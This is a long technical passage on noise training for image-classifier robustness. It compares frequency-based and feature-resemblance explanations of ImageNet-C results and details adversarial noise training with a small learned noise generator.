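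Two findings suggest that noise training does more than add a denoising filter at the input. Jang and colleagues compared the activity of ordinary and noise-trained networks layer by layer and found changes throughout, with the benefit increasing towards the higher layers. Dodge and Karam looked for images that would strongly activate individual neurons near the end of VGG16's convolutional layers. After fine-tuning, they could no longer find such images for some neurons. They suggest that a network may gain robustness partly by switching neurons off.

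A recent experiment asks more directly which corruptions resemble one another inside a network. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, worked with a small convolutional network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on clean images.
2. Feed it clean and corrupted versions of the same images, and record how the corruption changes the outputs of an early layer. The covariance of these changes describes which outputs move and which move together.
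3. Add random noise with that covariance to the layer's outputs, and retrain only the later layers, still on clean images.
4. Test the network on the same corruption and on others.

At the fourth of five severities, training on noise with the same covariance as the test corruption raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on Gaussian noise and from 57% to 82% on impulse noise. Training on noise of the same strength but without this structure gave 62% and 69%, respectively. Most covariances, such as those from motion blur, rotation and partial obstruction, were useless for other corruptions. Gaussian and impulse noise were the most compatible pair, and either could largely substitute for the other.

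This fits the transfer seen on ImageNet-C. Gaussian and impulse noise affect a network trained only on clean images in much the same way, so preparing it for one should also prepare it for the other. But Preble and colleagues froze the early layers after clean training and never trained on noisy images, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained every layer on strong noise from the start, which both allowed and pushed the early layers to specialise. A specialised network could then respond quite differently to two noises that affect an ordinary network in similar ways.

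## Why noise training helps some corruptions and harms others

Gaussian and impulse noise affect an ordinary network in similar ways, which helps explain why training on one prepares it for the other. This similarity doesn't explain why noise training also improves accuracy on defocused and pixelated photographs, or why it can lower accuracy on fog and contrast corruptions. Researchers have proposed two explanations, one based on how fine the detail is that a corruption disturbs, and the other on how similarly the corruption and the training images affect a network.

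### Coarse and fine patterns

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each made of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. A pattern's *spatial frequency* is the number of cycles (one light stripe plus one dark) that fit across the image. Low-frequency patterns carry the layout and large shapes, while high-frequency ones carry edges, texture and grain. The Fourier transform calculates each pattern's strength, and the pattern's energy is the square of that strength.

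Most of a photograph's energy lies in its coarse patterns. As a rule of thumb, energy falls with the square of frequency, so a pattern with 100 cycles has 1/625 of the energy of one with 4 cycles. Gaussian noise is *white*, meaning it has the same average energy, $\sigma^2$, at every frequency.

If clipping is ignored, the rule of thumb gives a pattern with $f$ cycles an energy of about $77/f^2$ in one colour channel of a full-size ImageNet image with a standard deviation of 0.225. Dividing this energy by the noise variance $\sigma^2$ gives the signal-to-noise ratio.

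| Cycles across the image | Photograph's energy | Ratio at $\sigma=0.1$ | Ratio at $\sigma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 480 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 19 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise is stronger than the photograph at all spatial frequencies above about 18 cycles per image width. At $\sigma=0.1$, this is true only above about 88 cycles, close to the limit of 112 for images of this width.

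Training on such images should make a network rely less on fine detail. The best linear filter for reconstructing the photograph would multiply each pattern by $S/(S+N)$, where $S$ is the photograph's energy in that pattern and $N$ is the noise's. At $\sigma=0.5$ that factor is 0.95 for 4 cycles, 0.44 for 20 and 0.03 for 100. A classifier doesn't reconstruct images, but noise similarly makes fine patterns less useful for classification.

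A network that relies on coarse patterns should cope better with noise and with blur, which removes fine detail the network no longer needs. It should do worse on fog, which covers the picture with coarse cloud. The calculation may also explain why training at $\sigma=0.5$ helped more with blur than weaker noise did.

The prediction for contrast is less certain than it seems, because reducing contrast weakens coarse and fine patterns by the same factor. Coarse patterns change most in absolute terms only because they contain most of a photograph's energy.

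### Measuring sensitivity to each frequency

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested this explanation by adding one wave pattern at a time to test images:

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a single wave of Euclidean length 1, $i$ and $j$ give its horizontal and vertical frequency, $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. They perturbed each colour channel separately and measured the network's error rate at every frequency. Plotting the error rates as colours on a grid, with the lowest frequency in the middle, gives a map of the network's sensitivity. The strength $v$ was 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet, where the perturbation shifts a typical colour value by about 0.07.

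The ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adding a faint wave at some frequencies cut their ImageNet accuracy to below 30%. Gaussian training made the networks much more robust to high frequencies on both datasets, but slightly less robust to the very lowest. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which uses a perturbation computed separately for each image, had a similar effect.

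A second test used random noise of constant total strength, restricted to a band of frequencies. On noise with only the coarsest patterns, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network made less than half as many errors as either the Gaussian-trained or the adversarially trained network. Both of those networks did far better than the ordinary one on noise with only fine patterns.

To connect these results to the benchmark, Yin and colleagues calculated what fraction of each corruption's energy is at high frequencies. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted image and $H$ a filter that removes low frequencies, the fraction is

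$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2},$$

averaged over images and severities. They then plotted each network's change in accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C corruptions against this fraction. For both Gaussian and adversarial training, accuracy tended to rise on corruptions with a high fraction and to fall on those with a low one.

"High frequency" is a broad category here because the filter's definition includes every pattern with at least three cycles both across and down a CIFAR-10 image. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) divides the spectrum into four bands and classes much of what earlier work called high frequency as middle frequency. The CIFAR-10 correlation is therefore better evidence that very coarse patterns differ from everything else than that the finest detail has a special role.

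### Removing fine detail without adding noise

The most useful control in this work is a network trained without noise, with a low-pass filter in front of it that removes fine patterns from the image. This forces the network to rely on coarse patterns. The filter keeps patterns up to about 7 cycles on CIFAR-10 and 22 on ImageNet. If noise training worked only by shifting a network towards coarse patterns, the filtered network and the noise-trained network should improve and worsen on the same corruptions.

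The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary network, calculated from the published scores. Here Gaussian training means adding noise to every training image, at a random level up to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. The ImageNet tests used uncompressed images.

| Corruption | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, low-pass | ImageNet, Gaussian | ImageNet, low-pass |
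|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | −2.6 | −3.9 | −2.0 | −5.4 |
| Shot noise | +24.6 | +6.7 | +25.3 | +6.0 |
| Impulse noise | +28.8 | +5.7 | +25.8 | +5.3 |
| Frosted glass | +23.7 | +30.9 | +10.3 | +18.1 |
| Defocus | −0.9 | +6.1 | +2.7 | +7.8 |
| Zoom blur | +1.2 | +9.4 | −0.1 | +5.1 |
| Pixelation | +16.7 | +18.4 | +3.5 | +9.6 |
| JPEG | +10.7 | +4.0 | +3.7 | −9.4 |
| Fog | −18.0 | −8.1 | −9.8 | −16.8 |
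| Contrast | −25.2 | −13.1 | −8.7 | −9.8 |

The fog and contrast results are the best evidence for the frequency explanation. Deleting fine detail lowered accuracy on both corruptions in a network never trained on noise, so relying on coarse patterns is enough to reduce accuracy. Deleting the coarsest patterns, including the average brightness, raised ImageNet accuracy by 7 points on fog and 5 on contrast, but slightly lowered accuracy on both corruptions on CIFAR-10.

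On the noise corruptions, the low-pass network achieved only about a fifth to a quarter of the gain that noise training did, so the explanation is incomplete. White noise also disturbs the coarse patterns that pass through the filter, and a network apparently has to train on noise to tolerate that.

The low-pass network improved on all the blurs, as expected, but the Gaussian-trained network improved substantially only on frosted glass blur. Training on Gaussian noise seems to shift a network towards coarse patterns, but not enough to help much with the other blurs.

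The signal-to-noise argument also fits CIFAR-10 less well than ImageNet. A 32-pixel-wide image holds at most 16 cycles, and by the same rule of thumb, noise at $\sigma=0.1$ is only just as strong as the photograph's signal at that frequency. The noise therefore leaves the detail largely visible, yet the losses on fog and contrast are larger than on ImageNet.

These losses aren't inevitable, since Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost little accuracy on fog and none on contrast. Half the images in each of its training batches were clean, which kept fine detail useful for classification during training. Its pretrained starting weights and the compressed test files may also have contributed.

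### Training on noise shaped like fog

Training on coarse noise does not always protect a network against coarse corruptions, so frequency is not all that matters. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", random noise that has the same typical strength as the fog corruption at every frequency, and its accuracy on fog became much worse.

| Fog severity | Ordinary (%) | Trained on fog noise (%) |
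|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

As expected, the training made the network more robust to single low-frequency waves, but that robustness didn't carry over to fog. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can do without fine detail but not without the coarse patterns that make up most of a photograph. Their filtering experiments support this, since accuracy fell much faster when they removed coarse patterns than when they removed fine ones.

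Another likely reason is that fog also reduces contrast, which random noise with a matching spectrum doesn't reproduce. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeated the spectrum measurements on a logarithmic scale and found that fog also alters high frequencies, which the original plots were too coarse to show. A general loss of contrast would have that effect. Perhaps noise training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns of any size, and fog and low contrast make the whole picture faint. Nobody in this literature seems to have tested that explanation directly.

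### Resemblance between training images and corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, propose a different explanation. An *augmentation* is any alteration of the training images, such as added noise or a small rotation. They argue that an augmentation helps with a corruption to the extent that a network represents the two similarly, even if the algorithms that produce them are unrelated. For example, overlaying shifted copies of an image gives something close to motion blur. In their experiments, training on geometric augmentations of this kind made networks more robust to motion blur, even though they had not trained on it, while colour changes gave no benefit.

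Their measure of resemblance has three steps:

1. Take a network trained without the augmentations under study, and let $\hat f(x)$ be the output of its last hidden layer for image $x$.
2. Describe an alteration $t$ by how far it moves this output on average: $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)]$.
3. Draw a large sample $A$ of augmentations and find the one closest to the average version of the corruption.

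The result is the *minimal sample distance*:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|.$$

The minimum in this formula reflects an experiment in which they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise. A few training examples similar to the corruption are enough, so the closest augmentation matters more than the average one. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues also found that a small share of noisy images was sufficient.

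To test the measure, Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations, five geometric and four colour-based. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It was 0.90 for impulse noise, 0.86 for motion blur, 0.68 for fog and 0.66 for contrast, but only 0.35 for pixelation, 0.33 for JPEG and 0.27 for brightness.

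The number of augmentations in a combination is a possible confounder. Using more augmentations produces more varied images, which lowers the minimum distance to almost any corruption, and varied training might help for reasons unrelated to distance. But adding an augmentation reduced the distance mainly to the corruptions it resembles. For example, horizontal shifts brought a combination closer to motion blur but not to impulse noise.

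None of the nine augmentations was noise. The relevant case for noise training is Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise only inside a square patch of each training image. It came out close to the noise corruptions, as expected, and also to frosted glass. Frosted glass shuffles neighbouring pixels at random, so it affects the network more like noise than like blur. Unlike the frequency explanation, this explains why Gaussian training on CIFAR-10 helps a lot with frosted glass but little with defocus.

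### ImageNet-C-bar

If augmentations help only with corruptions that resemble them, a method could do well on ImageNet-C and poorly on other corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to test this. They created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in feature space. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 had about the same accuracy on both benchmarks, 41.9% on ImageNet-C and 42.3% on ImageNet-C-bar.

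The next table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the ordinary network. Rusak and colleagues trained the learned-noise network against a noise generator.

| Test | Patch Gaussian | Learned noise | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C average | +8.8 | +9.3 | +8.9 |
| ImageNet-C-bar average | +1.1 | +3.8 | +5.3 |
| Blue noise (mostly fine patterns) | +8.3 | +32.8 | +25.4 |
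| Single-frequency waves | +2.3 | +15.3 | +11.6 |
| Concentric sine waves | +2.6 | +8.3 | +8.4 |
| Brown noise (mostly coarse patterns) | −1.4 | −3.5 | −1.3 |
| Plasma noise (cloud-like) | −2.4 | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Checkerboard (hides parts of the image) | +0.9 | −7.5 | +3.3 |

The three methods are nearly equal on ImageNet-C, but noise in patches loses almost all its advantage on the new corruptions. Its average error on these, excluding blue noise and the checkerboard, is 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary network. Five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, including a vision transformer, showed no consistent drop, so the new benchmark isn't simply harder.

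The learned-noise figures come from a single network with different training settings. The Patch Gaussian and AugMix figures are averages over five training runs.

### Where the two explanations disagree

Both explanations predict large gains on noise. They differ in what they predict for other corruptions, and each is right about only some of them.

The results on blue noise favour the frequency explanation. Blue noise ranked among the corruptions furthest from ImageNet-C, which includes Gaussian noise. A method that learned only to handle similar images should therefore have gained little on it, but the learned-noise network gained 33 points. Mintun and colleagues concede that blue noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their distance measure may have failed, perhaps because one adds dark pixels and the other bright ones. The frequency explanation also correctly predicts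 the losses on brown and plasma noise.

The resemblance explanation can explain why an augmentation fails to help, but not why one would do harm, so it doesn't account for the losses on fog and contrast. In fact, Mintun and colleagues report that adding dissimilar augmentations usually does little or no harm, provided that a similar one is also present.

The frosted-glass result supports the resemblance explanation, and the fog-noise result is at least evidence against the frequency explanation. Resemblance could explain the fog-noise result if fog noise and fog shift a network's features in different directions, but neither group reports the distance between those shifts.

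Chromatic aberration, a lens fault that shifts the colours of an image relative to one another, does not fit either explanation well. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new benchmark, Patch Gaussian training lowered accuracy on this corruption from 57% to about 41%. The fault mostly changes edges, so a network that relies less on fine detail should have done better.

The two ideas together fit the evidence better than either alone. Resemblance to the training noise seems to account for most of the gain on noise and frosted glass, while a shift towards coarse patterns accounts for part of the loss on fog and contrast and perhaps for the gain on defocus at $\sigma=0.5$.

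Training on augmentations that resemble a corruption may help partly through batch normalisation. Mintun and colleagues took a network trained on ordinary images and recalculated only its stored batch-normalisation averages on augmented images, leaving the weights unchanged. The distance between the augmentations and a corruption still correlated strongly with error on that corruption, though less than after full training.

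### Tests across many networks

A stronger version of the frequency explanation would be that the more a network relies on coarse patterns, the more robust it is overall. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested this on 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training. They filtered the test images to keep only the coarsest or the finest 10% to 40% of the spectrum, then divided each network's accuracy on the filtered images by its accuracy on normal images.

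Across all 48 networks, performance on coarse patterns did not correlate meaningfully with robustness. Performance on fine patterns correlated positively with robustness, though the benefit levelled off once a network could use a little fine detail. Even the best network recognised only 9% of images from fine patterns alone.

This rules out the strong version, but it doesn't contradict Yin and colleagues, who predicted gains on some corruptions and losses on others. An average over a benchmark can hide both. The result also depends heavily on the adversarially trained networks in the sample. Without them, Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate positive correlation between reliance on coarse patterns and robustness.

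### Vision transformers

The frequency explanation comes from work on convolutional networks, and vision transformers may be sensitive to different frequencies even before noise training. *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022) reports that self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine patches, smooths away fine patterns, while convolutions amplify them. Coarse noise harmed the transformer most and fine noise harmed a ResNet most. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) likewise found that deleting fine detail reduced accuracy more for convolutional networks than for transformers.

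A sensitivity map in *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) seems to conflict with this, because it shows an ordinary transformer making many errors on high-frequency waves. The conflict may not be real, since a network that makes little use of fine detail can still make errors when someone adds a lot of it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relies less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and more on middle frequencies than the other two ImageNet models in the comparison. Its evidence is the spectrum of the perturbations that fool each model.

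If transformers already rely on coarse patterns, noise training should change them less. *FastDINOv2* includes a fairly direct test, which compares a small transformer trained with patches of Gaussian noise to one trained the same way without them. On ImageNet-100, the patches raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 21.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy rose about two points on both fog and contrast, but fell one point on defocus and two on Gaussian blur. The frequency explanation predicts the gain on noise but the opposite of the other changes. *FastDINOv2* still describes the result as a shift towards low frequencies, based on the noise scores. The changes on fog, contrast and blur are small and come from a single network trained each way. The area outside the patch also stays clean, so the network can still benefit from using fine detail.

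The transformers that Gao and colleagues fine-tuned are a second difficult case. Training on blur did not help with noise, or the reverse, even though both corruptions make fine detail unreliable. The reason may again be that using fine detail is different from being disturbed by it. A network trained on blurred images learns to manage without fine detail, but those images never contain too much of it, so the training does not make the network less sensitive to it. Dodge and Karam's blur-trained network also gained nothing on noise, which is consistent with this explanation.

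Gao and colleagues also looked for changes inside the blur-trained transformer using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features of clean images with those of blurred copies, and the similarity was almost the same before and after fine-tuning. Short fine-tuning may therefore improve how a transformer uses its existing features without making those features more robust.

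## Learning the most harmful noise and training against it

Gaussian noise is easy to generate, but there is no reason to think it is the most useful noise for training a classifier. Rusak and colleagues therefore trained a small second network, the *noise generator*, to produce noise that harms the classifier as much as possible, and then trained the classifier on that noise. They call this method adversarial noise training (ANT).

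The noise is adversarial in a weaker sense than an adversarial example is, because the generator never receives the image and so can't tailor a perturbation to it. The generator learns only a distribution, from which new noise can be drawn for any image.

### The noise generator

The generator produces noise for one image in four steps:

1. Draw a standard normal number for every colour value. The result, $z$, has the same shape as the image, with three numbers per pixel.
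2. Pass $z$ through four convolution layers with 1-by-1 kernels. The first three have 20 outputs per pixel and set negative outputs to zero (an operation called ReLU). The last has three outputs, one per colour.
3. Add the original $z$ to the result. This shortcut is a *skip connection*.
4. Multiply everything by one factor, chosen so that the change to the image after clipping has a fixed Euclidean length $\varepsilon$.

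A convolution layer computes each output from a small window of its input, with the same weights at every position. A 1-by-1 kernel has a window of one pixel, so the noise at pixel $p$ depends only on the three random numbers at that pixel. If $h_\phi$ stands for the four layers with weights $\phi$, the noise before rescaling is

$$g_\phi(z)_p=z_p+h_\phi(z_p).$$

The random numbers at two different pixels are independent, and functions of independent random numbers are also independent. The noise at one pixel therefore carries no information about the noise at its neighbour, and it follows the same distribution everywhere. However long this generator trains, it can't learn to draw blobs, stripes or edges. (The common factor in step 4 links the pixels slightly, but it averages over so many values that the effect is negligible.)

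The paper's formula treats all colour values as independent, which is not quite accurate. The generator's layers mix the three colours of a pixel, so the red, green and blue values can rise and fall together.

*Appendix to Increasing the robustness of DNNs against image corruptions*, a supplement to the same work under another title, lists the size of each layer. A layer has one weight for every pair of input and output, plus one constant per output, so a generator for colour images has

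$$(3\cdot20+20)+(20\cdot20+20)+(20\cdot20+20)+(20\cdot3+3)=80+420+420+63=983$$

parameters. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million. The generator can be this small because it only has to learn one function from three numbers to three numbers. It can still produce very different noises. A unit that subtracts 2 from a normal random number and then applies ReLU outputs zero about 98% of the time, for example, which gives rare, isolated specks.

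Rusak and colleagues set the initial weights to small numbers, so $h_\phi$ contributes almost nothing at first and the skip connection makes the generator produce ordinary Gaussian noise. Training then moves the generator's output away from Gaussian noise.

Without the fixed length, the generator could raise the classifier's loss simply by making the noise stronger. Finding the right factor in step 4 is easy despite the clipping. Let $\eta_i$ be the unscaled noise at colour value $i$, $\gamma$ the factor, and $b_i$ the distance from that colour value to the end of the range towards which the noise pushes it. The squared length of the change is

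$$\sum_i\min\big(\gamma^2\eta_i^2,\;b_i^2\big).$$

Each term grows in proportion to $\gamma^2$ until the value reaches black or full brightness, and then stays constant. The sum is therefore piecewise linear in $\gamma^2$, so one can solve for the factor exactly. Rusak and colleagues chose a single length because Gaussian training had worked best with a single noise level. They also tried a length that grew with the classifier's accuracy, but this did not help.

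To train the generator, they hold the classifier's weights $\theta$ fixed and maximise its average loss:

$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\gamma\,g_\phi(z))),y\big).$$

Training the generator requires only samples from the noise distribution, not a formula for it. For each sample, the chain rule gives the effect of each generator weight on the loss through the noise, the noisy image and the classifier. The update then moves the weights a small step in the direction that raises the loss.

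### How little of this noise fools a classifier

Rusak and colleagues first trained a generator against an ordinary ResNet-50 with fixed weights. They then scaled samples of the learned noise up from zero until the network misclassified the image, as they had done with Gaussian noise. The noise's median length at misclassification was 16.2, compared with 39.0 for Gaussian noise and 39.1 for uniform noise.

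Noise of length 16.2, spread over the 150,528 colour values of an image, typically shifts each value by 0.042, or about 11 of the 256 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A length of 39.0 corresponds to a shift of 0.10, or about 26 steps. Another table in the paper gives a length of 15.7 for the learned noise, averaged over four generators trained from different random starts. The standard deviation is 0.6, so the random start has little effect on this length.

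Part of the extra strength may come from colour, because averaging a pixel's three colour channels does not weaken grey noise. If the generator had only learned to make Gaussian noise grey, the median length for a network that averages colours would fall by a factor of $\sqrt3$, from 39.0 to about 22.5. The remaining difference would have to come from the shape of the distribution, or from colour shifts that ResNet-50 is sensitive to. The paper does not separate these effects.

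The generator is not guaranteed to find the worst possible noise of its kind, because gradient steps can end at a local optimum. The true worst case could need an even shorter length than 16.

### Training both networks together

A classifier trained on one learned noise could become robust to that noise and remain vulnerable to the next. ANT therefore trains the two networks against each other:

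$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{clip}(x+\gamma\,g_\phi(z))),y\big).$$

The generator changes its weights to raise the loss and the classifier changes its own to lower it. In practice, Rusak and colleagues start from a pretrained ResNet-50 and repeat the following loop for 80 epochs:

1. Update the generator for some steps while the classifier stays fixed.
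2. Update the classifier for some steps while the generator stays fixed. In each batch, 50% of the images are clean, 30% carry noise from the current generator and 20% carry noise from earlier generators. With 70 images per batch, that makes 35, 21 and 14.
3. At regular intervals, save a copy of the generator for later use.
4. Every 0.33 epochs, stop, train a new generator from scratch against the classifier as it now is, and replace the old generator with it.

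At $\varepsilon=135$, the noise has the same average $\ell_2$ norm as clipped Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.5$. The classifier trains for roughly 6,000 steps between generator replacements and trains against about 240 generators in all. Every generator update also requires passing images through the classifier, so ANT takes more compute than training on Gaussian noise.

The clean half of the batch preserves accuracy on clean photographs. The ANT-trained network labels 76.0% of them correctly, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network.

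Reusing noise from saved generators prevents forgetting. Once the classifier is robust to one kind of noise, the generator switches to another. If the classifier then trained only on the new noise, it could lose its robustness to the old one, and the two networks could cycle through the same kinds of noise without making progress. The idea comes from *experience replay* in reinforcement learning, which means training again on stored past events.

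Replay probably works with so few images per old generator because many of the old noises resemble one another. If the researchers saved only one copy per generator, more than 200 noises would eventually have to share 14 images per batch. Each old generator gets far less than the 5% share of degraded images that was enough in the experiments of Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues.

Replacing the generator guards against a different failure, in which a generator that has adapted to an earlier state of the classifier can get stuck on noise the classifier now handles well, even though much more harmful noise exists. Further small steps may not reach that noise, but starting again with a new generator might. Rusak and colleagues call this replacement crucial for training a robust classifier, though they report no score for training without it.

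### Resistance to noise after training

Rusak and colleagues then trained four new generators against each finished network and repeated the scaling test. The table gives the median length of noise at which each network first failed. The last column also gives the standard deviation over the four generators.

| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Newly learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 ± 0.6 |
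| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 ± 3.9 |
| Gaussian, five levels from 0.08 to 0.38 | 130.1 | 130.7 | 24.0 ± 2.2 |
| ANT | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 ± 5.7 |

ANT makes the network more robust to learned noise, which is what it directly trains for. A newly trained generator needs noise with a norm six times as large to fool the ANT network as to fool the ordinary one, and three times as large as to fool the network trained at $\sigma=0.5$.

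The network trained on five levels of Gaussian noise comes within 5% of ANT against Gaussian noise, but it is much weaker against learned noise, where it does worse than the network trained at $\sigma=0.5$. Its robustness therefore seems fairly specific to noise that affects it the way Gaussian noise does, which evidently includes uniform noise.

The difference between ANT and training at $\sigma=0.5$ is more surprising. Both networks trained on noise with a length of about 135, yet the Gaussian-trained network typically fails at 74.8, in the gap between its clean and noisy training images. The ANT network has no weakness at that length. A plausible explanation is that noise of the same length can be distributed very differently over the image. By the ImageNet averages, turning about 40% of the colour values black or fully bright at random also gives a length of 135, but leaves the other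 60% unchanged. Training on many such distributions exposes a classifier to some regions with heavy noise and others with almost none. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

### Scores on ImageNet-C

Across the whole benchmark, ANT reaches 51.1%, 1.7 points more than Gaussian training at $\sigma=0.5$. The group averages in the next table come from the scores Rusak and colleagues published for each corruption. They reported these scores to one decimal place for the ordinary network and as whole numbers for the other three.

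| | Ordinary (%) | Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ (%) | Gaussian, five levels (%) | ANT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 corruptions) | 26.7 | 58.0 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Blur (4) | 35.1 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 41.8 |
| Weather (4) | 46.1 | 47.8 | 47.3 | 49.0 |
| Digital (4) | 45.6 | 51.5 | 49.8 | 52.3 |
| All 15 | 39.2 | 49.4 | 49.2 | 51.1 |
| 12 non-noise corruptions | 42.3 | 47.1 | 45.2 | 47.7 |

Most of the extra gain comes from the three noise corruptions. An average improvement of 1.7 points over 15 corruptions totals 25.5 points. The 12 non-noise corruptions improve by an average of 0.6 points, which accounts for 7.2 of that total. The noise corruptions account for the other 18.3, or about 70%. (Using the whole-number scores, their share would be nearer 80%.) ANT also lowers the mCE from 64.5% to 62.5%, according to the results that Rusak and colleagues published with their code.

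On the noise corruptions, however, five-level Gaussian training does as well as ANT without a generator. ANT's advantage is that it performs well on both noise and the other corruptions. Five-level training is clearly worse than ANT on the other corruptions, while training at $\sigma=0.5$ is clearly worse on noise and slightly worse on the rest.

A fairer Gaussian baseline would mix weak noise with noise at 0.5 or above. Rusak and colleagues trained networks on two such mixtures, one adding 0.5 to the five levels and the other adding both 0.5 and 0.6. They plot the results without listing scores for each corruption, and conclude that sampling from several levels reduces accuracy on non-noise corruptions.

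Outside the noise group, ANT's lead over training at $\sigma=0.5$ comes from a few corruptions. Its accuracy is four points higher on contrast (43% against 39%) and two points higher on both frost and brightness. It is two points lower on zoom blur and one point lower on both frosted glass and elastic distortion. Both networks score 44% on fog, below the ordinary network's 46%, so choosing the noise adversarially doesn't remove the loss on fog.

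### Which parts of the method matter

Rusak and colleagues also trained networks with parts of the method removed or changed.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean (%) | All 15 corruptions (%) | 12 non-noise corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANT with four generator layers (983 parameters) | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Without replay | 75.7 | 48.9 | 46.5 |
| Noise drawn at random from learned distributions | not given | 51.1 | 47.3 |
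| One generator layer (12 parameters) | 75.1 | 49.5 | 46.6 |
| Two layers (143) | 75.5 | 50.8 | 47.2 |
| Three layers (563) | 75.3 | 50.7 | 47.2 |
| Five layers (1,403) | 74.0 | 50.7 | 47.0 |
| Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

Without replay, ANT does slightly worse than plain Gaussian noise. Most of the drop is on the noise corruptions, where the average falls from 65% to about 58%, the same as training at $\sigma=0.5$. The four-point advantage on contrast also disappears. A generator that always produces the currently most harmful noise is therefore not enough, and may not even help. The classifier also has to keep training on earlier noises.

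The version with randomly drawn noise supports the same conclusion. The paper's one-sentence description seems to mean that the classifier trained on noise from the collected distributions, without a generator that responded to its progress. If so, training the two networks against each other adds nothing on the full benchmark and only 0.4 points on the non-noise corruptions. The search for harmful noise would then be useful mainly for collecting varied training noise. Someone could perhaps collect it once and reuse it, with little more compute than Gaussian training needs.

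With a single layer and presumably no ReLU after it, the generator's noise at a pixel is $z_p+Wz_p+b$, where $W$ is a 3-by-3 matrix and $b$ a constant colour shift. A linear function of Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, so this generator can only change how the three colours vary together and make the whole image slightly brighter, darker or tinted. Training with it gives a score of 49.5%, practically the same as training with plain Gaussian noise. A second layer allows other distributions and raises the score to 50.8%, and further layers make little difference. The improvement over plain Gaussian training therefore seems to come almost entirely from making the noise non-Gaussian.

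The depth experiments also indicate how much scores vary for no clear reason. Accuracy on clean images ranges from 74.0% to 76.0%, with no consistent relation to the number of layers. With two, three or five layers, ANT scores between 47.0% and 47.2% on the non-noise corruptions, about the same as the 47.1% from Gaussian training. Only the four-layer version, which the researchers used everywhere else, has the 0.6-point advantage. The advantage on the full benchmark is more reliable, at 1.3 to 1.7 points for every generator with at least two layers.

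Rusak and colleagues don't report training the same classifier more than once. Their four runs with different random starts varied only the noise generators that attacked an already trained network, so they don't show how much ImageNet-C scores vary between training runs of the classifier. ANT's 0.6-point advantage on the non-noise corruptions is therefore weak evidence that it transfers better than training on Gaussian noise.

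### Noise that spans neighbouring pixels

Snow and rain cover several adjacent pixels, so noise that is independent between pixels can't imitate them. Rusak and colleagues therefore built a second generator in which one layer uses 3-by-3 kernels, which raises the number of parameters to 4,183. They call training against this generator ANT3x3, and training against the one with only 1-by-1 kernels ANT1x1.

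Each output pixel now depends on a 3-by-3 patch of the random input. Patches around nearby pixels overlap, so the noise at those pixels is correlated. Rusak and colleagues give the range of this correlation as 3 by 3 pixels. Strictly, it can extend two pixels in each direction, because patches centred two pixels apart still share a column or row of input. The generator can produce small flecks and short streaks, but no larger patterns.

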